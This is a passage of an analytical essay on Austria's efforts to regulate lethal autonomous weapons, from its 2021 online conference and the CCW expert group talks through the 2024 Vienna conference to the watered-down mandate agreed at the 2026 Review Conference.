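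So far this has not carried over into military law. According to Digital Watch, the Austrian ambassador Aloisia Wörgetter told the Strasbourg meeting in 2025 that her country had tried and failed to include defence in the Council of Europe's AI convention, and that no similar binding framework existed for the military. Moyes had used civilian law more cautiously. He cited the EU's data protection regulation, which gives people a right not to be subject to certain fully automated decisions. He did not think the regulation bound armies, but he thought European governments had already accepted that automated decisions can require new law.

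### Time to think in a crisis

Sauer told the security panel that in networked weapon systems, software already performs most steps, from surveillance to targeting, and a person only approves the attack. Armies keep this human approval as a matter of doctrine and could technically remove it now.

Sauer based his argument for keeping human control on the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Military advisers urged President Kennedy to launch air strikes, but he stalled, which left time to de-escalate. Weapons that respond at machine speed would shorten that time. If both sides had them, a false alarm could lead to an exchange of fire before anyone understood what was happening. Sauer said that people also make mistakes, but they don't all make the same one at the same moment.

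The analogy is limited because Kennedy was deciding whether to attack another country, and a president could keep that decision while letting a ship defend itself automatically. Sauer's argument therefore depends on small automatic clashes escalating into larger ones. Such escalation is plausible when forces are close together and on alert, but a crisis in which delay helped does not show how likely it is.

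Vint Cerf, one of the inventors of the internet, told the June 2025 meeting that armed forces need computers to respond fast enough to hypersonic weapons and large drone attacks. He thought it was hard to say how people could keep control of targeting in such cases. Sauer had partly answered this at the VCDNP webinar. He said a frigate's defences can fire autonomously for brief periods in uncluttered surroundings and still count as under human control, because people have set the conditions and can foresee the effects. In a city, however, a person would have to control every action of a robotic tank's gun turret.

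The ICRC's proposals would allow the frigate's autonomous defences, since incoming missiles are military objects by nature. Defending a city against drones is harder to reconcile with the proposals. By 2026 the ICRC wanted to confine autonomous weapons to situations without civilians, but a city's air defences have to work above civilians. Taken literally, the limit would rule out autonomous defence where a population might need it most. An exception for weapons that hit only uncrewed targets in the air might solve this, though debris would still fall on the people below.

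Patricia Lewis, research director for international security at Chatham House, a London think tank, also wanted to slow decisions down. She recalled that the world had come close to accidental nuclear war many times, and that the chance decisions of individuals had prevented it. Such decisions are an unreliable safeguard, but an automatic response would leave no room for them. In cyber conflict, she said, machines already respond to machines, and people control little beyond the decision to deploy the software. She feared what would happen once machines could respond with attacks on their own. Lewis saw international regulation as the only solution, but warned that some countries felt entitled to ignore existing law.

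### The survey of AI researchers

Emilia Javorsky, of the Future of Life Institute, told the panel that 74 per cent of researchers opposed autonomous weapons, about a third would resign if forced to work on them, and a quarter would speak out publicly. Acheson and Pytlak attribute these figures to the institute's own surveys, but they probably come from *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021). *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* reported that 31 per cent of researchers would resign or threaten to, and that 25 per cent would speak out publicly. Those willing to resign made up 42 per cent of the opponents, which implies that 74 per cent of researchers were opposed (31 divided by 42).

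The team emailed 3,030 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Between 16 September and 13 October 2019, 524 of them (17 per cent) completed at least part of the survey. Each respondent saw two of three military uses of AI, chosen at random, so about two thirds would have been asked about weapons. For that use, the team asked whether they supported or opposed researchers in their country developing lethal autonomous weapons for its military, and defined these as systems "capable of targeting and firing on their own" once a human has activated them. Of those asked, 58 per cent were strongly opposed.

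This is good evidence that many AI researchers did not want their colleagues to build such weapons, but it does not show that 74 per cent wanted a ban. Another question came closer to measuring support for a ban. Researchers rated how important it was to manage various issues over the next ten years, and they gave developing treaties against the "misuse" of these weapons 2.47 out of 3, between somewhat and very important, though a person can oppose misuse and still accept some uses.

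The survey is also weak evidence of the "public conscience" in the Martens clause, because Zhang and colleagues found that researchers working in the United States trusted the US military much less than the American public did. The survey gives even less support to O'Sullivan's claim that people in technology almost unanimously expected these weapons to fail, since respondents gave their opinion of the work, not of its chances of success.

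### Rivals who do not follow the rules

Javorsky listed other fears among technology workers, including the spread of the weapons to armed groups and a lower threshold for war. Tallis drew the opposite conclusion from the prospect of an arms race, telling both 2025 meetings that democracies were already in one and that losing to authoritarian states would be worse than taking part. Before Tallis spoke at the June meeting, the Austrian ambassador Stefan Pehringer argued that delaying regulation was against democracies' long-term interests, because limits would be harder to impose once the weapons had spread. He may be right about the spread, but his argument leaves open what a government should do if its main rival refuses to join a treaty.

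At the same meeting Chris Painter, a former American cyber ambassador, asked how countries could hold each other to account if some signed an agreement and then ignored it. The 2021 panels do not appear to have discussed inspection, and one of Sauer's observations suggests it would be difficult. If only doctrine requires a person's approval to fire, an inspector could examine a weapon closely and still not know whether its owner would use it without that approval.

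## From the 2021 conference to the 2024 Vienna meeting and the talks of 2026

### The Review Conference of December 2021

The Austrian Ministry for European and International Affairs had presented the September conference as a way to help the CCW's expert group, which had until December to agree on recommendations. The group met for 20 days between August and December, more than in any earlier year, but failed to agree on any substantive recommendations.

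The group's chair, Pecsteen de Buytswerve, had proposed that states record their progress in a political declaration and give the group a new mandate to work towards an "instrument" on these weapons. According to Bruun, India, Turkey and the United States thought the draft declaration went too far, while Austria, Brazil, Chile, Ireland and Mexico wanted it to do more than repeat the 2019 guiding principles. Some governments also disliked the word "instrument" because it seemed to imply a treaty. Russia wanted to renew the old mandate unchanged, and many delegations considered its opposition a significant obstacle.

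The group ended up with a few paragraphs, and in one of them it noted that it had reached no consensus. The substance went into a non-binding summary by the chair. Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work* lists what the chair thought states might be able to accept. For example, a human operator or commander would have to exercise judgement over the context in which a weapon operates, and nobody could lawfully use a weapon whose effects they could not limit as humanitarian law requires. Much of this restates existing law, so the group failed to adopt even a fairly modest text.

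The Review Conference met from 13 to 17 December and adopted a compromise that delegations had worked out informally. The group was to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", according to the mandate reproduced in the United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022). It would have ten days in 2022, although most delegations had wanted 15 or 20. The compromise did not include the treaty negotiations that Austria had gone to the conference to press for.

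Sixteen states, including Austria and Belgium, complained in a joint statement that governments should use a veto "responsibly and seldom". In September, Belgium had defended the CCW as the forum where everyone with a stake took part, but the consensus rule also lets any of them block a decision.

The group's ten days of meetings in 2022 produced very little. It did not adopt its agenda until 25 July, the first day of its second and final week, and was working on its draft report by the next day. Eleven states submitted a draft protocol, while six others, including Britain and the United States, submitted a list of principles and good practices. The group mentioned both kinds of proposal in its report, along with the view that no new law was needed. It agreed that states are responsible for wrongful acts involving these weapons, which was already the law, and recommended that it "intensify"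 its work. The campaigner Acheson (2022) called the report "hollowed out" in *Road to nowhere*, and that description seems fair.

### Austria's work in the General Assembly

Austria then took the subject to the UN General Assembly, where states vote. In October 2022, Austria delivered a joint statement on autonomous weapons to the First Committee on behalf of 70 states. These states wanted international rules and measures but did not insist on a treaty.

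A year later Austria put forward the Assembly's first resolution on the subject. The First Committee approved it on 1 November 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it as resolution 78/241 on 22 December by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. India and Russia voted against, and China and Israel abstained.

These numbers do not show how many governments wanted a treaty. In the resolution, the Assembly expressed concern about the weapons and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and report back, which a government could support while opposing any new law. Britain and the United States, for example, voted in favour but preferred voluntary limits. Austria gained a second forum for discussing the subject, where Russia could vote against a text but not block it.

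In October 2023 Guterres and the president of the ICRC had called on states to conclude a treaty by 2026. Austria endorsed the date.

Meanwhile, in November 2023, the CCW's members told the expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to the United Nations (2025). The group's Dutch chair said in a later briefing that this was its first three-year mandate (Netherlands Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*). The group was to report to the next Review Conference at the end of 2026, but preferably finish before the end of 2025. At an event described in VCDNP's *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a researcher named Dahlmann saw little reason to expect the group to overcome its lack of consensus. She thought the General Assembly resolution, a series of regional meetings and a conference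 planned for Vienna showed that most states wanted to move towards a treaty.

### "Humanity at the Crossroads"

That conference, "Humanity at the Crossroads: Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Challenge of Regulation", took place in Vienna's Hofburg palace on 29 and 30 April 2024. More than 1,000 people came, including delegates from 144 states. In a submission to the Secretary-General, Austria described it as the largest global gathering so far on autonomous weapons.

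Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Vienna Conference on Autonomous Weapon Systems* lists the foreign ministers of Albania, Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Sierra Leone as speakers, along with Schallenberg. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, gave the keynote speech. Twenty experts then spoke on four panels. Austrian diplomats shared the moderating with officials from the Netherlands and from three countries that had hosted regional conferences on the subject: Costa Rica, the Philippines and Sierra Leone. This gave a visible role to governments that had already done some of the organising.

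Fifty-six delegations also made statements, including Britain, Russia and the United States, three of the four states that had most clearly rejected new law in August 2021. The fourth, India, is not on the list of speakers, but China is. Opponents of a treaty therefore took part in the public discussion, whereas they had not been on the panels in 2021.

At the end, Austria presented a chair's summary. The Arms Control Association attributes it to Schallenberg, who chaired the conference, but according to the journal Ethik und Militär, Kmentt read it out. Austria found a "strong convergence" on the two-tier approach, under which states would explicitly prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot be used in line with international law or that are ethically unacceptable, and regulate all others. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the summary also contained a "strong commitment to work with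 urgency" for an international legal instrument. Austria compared the situation to the "Oppenheimer moment", named after the physicist who led the work on the first atomic bomb.

The commitment was in Austria's own words, so "our" did not mean that everyone in the hall had made it. Several governments had just disagreed with parts of the summary. Australia, Britain, Canada, Italy, Japan, Turkey and the United States still considered the CCW the most appropriate forum. The title of Human Rights Watch's *Resounding Support for a 'Killer Robots' Treaty* (2024) therefore slightly overstates the support. The organisers acknowledged that the conference had reached no conclusion on exactly how to regulate the weapons.

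The Arms Control Association named twelve states that supported treaty negotiations, including Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Germany, Pakistan and South Africa. Germany's position had changed the most, since it had not yet wanted a treaty in August 2021. The association also suggested that most participants wanted to abandon the CCW, but this is harder to establish. A government can want a treaty and still hope to negotiate it within the CCW, whose work Austria itself called "ongoing and valuable" in its submission.

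Observers also disagreed about the conference's purpose. Alexander Hoppenbrouwers argued that Austria organised it to push states to break with the existing discussions (VCDNP's *The Way Forward on Autonomous Weapons after the Vienna Conference*, 2024). In *Vienna Conference*, the campaign group Article 36 welcomed the General Assembly as a more inclusive forum. By contrast, the expert group's chair told the conference he hoped such initiatives would "further boost and stimulate" the work in Geneva (the Netherlands Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament's *GGE LAWS Statement Chair Vienna AWS Conference*). Austria sent the summary to the Secretary-General for the report the Assembly had requested.

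### How the two conferences differed

| | September 2021 | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Online, five hours over two afternoons | In person in Vienna, over two days |
| Attendance | No published figure | Over 1,000 people, with delegates from 144 states |
| Speakers | 4 on the opening panel, 12 experts, 2 video messages | Ministers and other senior figures, 20 experts |
| Themes | Law, ethics, international security | New technology and warfare, law and accountability, ethics and dignity, wider effects on society |
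| Role of governments | Three presented their views | 56 delegations made statements |
| Written outcome | No published chair's summary | Chair's summary |
| Intended forum | CCW expert group | General Assembly, alongside the CCW |

The pandemic, which forced the 2021 conference online, must account for part of the difference in size. But it does not explain why the 2021 programme had no session for government statements or why Austria published no summary, since both are possible online. In 2021 Austria had experts explain the problem to an audience that included diplomats, and in 2024 it also asked governments to take a public position.

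### Whether the first conference was a forerunner

The 2024 conference resembled the 2021 one. The same ministry organised both, under the same minister. Both had a panel on law and ethics, and the 2021 security panel's worries about arms races and a lower threshold for war came up again in 2024. Schallenberg made much the same argument at both, that technology was moving faster than politics.

Four of the twelve experts from 2021 (Javorsky, Lewis, Moyes and Sauer) sat on panels again in 2024, and Nakamitsu spoke at both conferences. This overlap is weaker evidence of a connection than it looks, because few people specialise in autonomous weapons and they meet often. Sauer, for instance, spoke at another event on the subject in Vienna a month after the 2021 conference.

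In its 2024 submission, Austria based meaningful human control on an understanding of how a weapon functions, an assessment of the context, and limits on duration, area, targets and the number of engagements. Moyes had argued for nearly all of this at the 2021 conference, but he had published his tests for human control a month earlier, and the ICRC had proposed similar limits in May 2021. Austria could have taken these ideas from either source, or from its own diplomats in Geneva, rather than from the conference.

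Austria was also more cautious than the ICRC about banning weapons that target people. Its submission proposed banning those that select and engage people "in a manner that violates the dignity and worth of the human person". Governments could read this as banning all such weapons or only some. Although the 2021 panels may have influenced other parts of Austria's policy, its submission did not clearly adopt the broader ban that several speakers had called for.

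The best evidence that the 2021 conference led to the 2024 one is the ministry's plan, recorded in the minutes of November 2021, to hold another Vienna conference in 2022 with like-minded states. The plan shows that officials were already thinking of a series, but the minutes do not present it as a result of the September meeting. The 2024 conference also came much later and included states that were far from like-minded.

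Austria's own account does not help the claim either. In the submission it listed what the 2024 conference had built on or what had complemented it:

- the work of the CCW, the Human Rights Council and the UN's telecommunications agency
- regional conferences in Costa Rica, Luxembourg, the Philippines, Sierra Leone, and Trinidad and Tobago
- an American political declaration on military AI, and a separate series of international meetings on the same subject.

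Austria's submission to the Secretary-General in the spring of 2024 does not mention the 2021 conference. The submission does include events that other governments had organised outside the UN, so its focus on international work may not explain the omission. By then the ministry does not seem to have considered the online conference an important step, or at least not one worth mentioning.

Later events better explain the 2024 conference. The CCW failed to agree on a treaty mandate in December 2021 and produced little in 2022. The General Assembly then asked governments to submit their views by May 2024, and a conference at the end of April was well timed to influence those views. Austria would have had much less reason to hold the 2024 conference if the expert group had reached the substantive outcome Austria said it wanted in 2021.

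The name may have encouraged people to connect the two. Article 36 called the 2021 event a "Vienna Conference", although it took place online.

### The treaty aim in 2025 and 2026

The expert group made some progress after that. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of its draft, according to the campaign coalition, now called Stop Killer Robots (2025). That autumn, 156 states voted in the First Committee for a resolution asking the CCW's members to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation". The Assembly was thus pressing the CCW to act, and had not opened treaty talks of its own. The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair's remarks in a United Nations meeting transcript.

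In October 2026, 163 states backed a new resolution in the First Committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The 2023 resolution had received 164 votes at the same stage. The texts differed, so the votes are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that support in the Assembly was already broad in 2023 and has hardly grown since.

The seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), while Israel, Russia and the United States were among the opponents. The main proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.

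*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed during the week. By Thursday evening negotiators had put the important parts in square brackets to mark them as not agreed. On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared, though nobody seemed to know what that was. Overnight it became a "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and then the presumption disappeared. At about two in the morning, the text still called for states to negotiate an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". By half past three, "prohibitions and restrictions" had gone and "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate".

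Wire reports support the main points of Løvold's account, though he favours binding rules and bases part of it on what delegates said in the corridors. Reuters described hours of argument over a few words and an outcome weakened by Russia's opposition. In AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, confirmed that some countries had rejected "negotiate" and accepted "elaborate" instead.

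The 128 members of the CCW have two years to agree by consensus on an instrument whose legal status they have not decided. Thöni told AFP that the work should establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can regulate. This is the two-tier approach, but according to Løvold the final mandate does not mention prohibitions, so any state can dispute Thöni's reading. Even if the members agree on a text, any one of them can still object to making it binding.

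The group's task has still progressed since December 2021, when it was to elaborate "possible measures", which could have meant almost anything, including a list of good practices. In 2023 its task became the elements of an instrument, and now it is to elaborate the instrument itself. This slow pace makes Schallenberg's expectation in 2021 of a treaty within a few years look very optimistic. Negotiations have not begun, although it is already 2026, the target date Austria had called appropriate.

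Thöni considered the result a significant achievement for humanitarian disarmament. A diplomat from a country that supports new law called it "disappointing but could have been much worse". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute considered it an "empty agreement" that would drag out the talks for years, and Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". These judgements conflict less than they seem to, because the members may still write a protocol under this mandate but are not obliged to. Russia and the United States have given little sign of wanting one.

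For that reason Løvold thinks supporters of binding rules will now have to look elsewhere. Reuters also reported that some observers and former military officers wanted states to be ready to consider a process outside the CCW. Austria and its partners are in roughly the same position as supporters of the landmine and cluster munition bans were after their own disappointing Review Conferences. However, no government had announced a separate process by the time the talks ended.

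Austria's political parties remain united on the issue. In April 2024, twelve days before the Vienna conference, parliament adopted an all-party motion urging the government to keep working for a legally binding instrument. On 30 November 2026, nine days after the Geneva talks ended, a parliamentary committee again voted unanimously on the subject.
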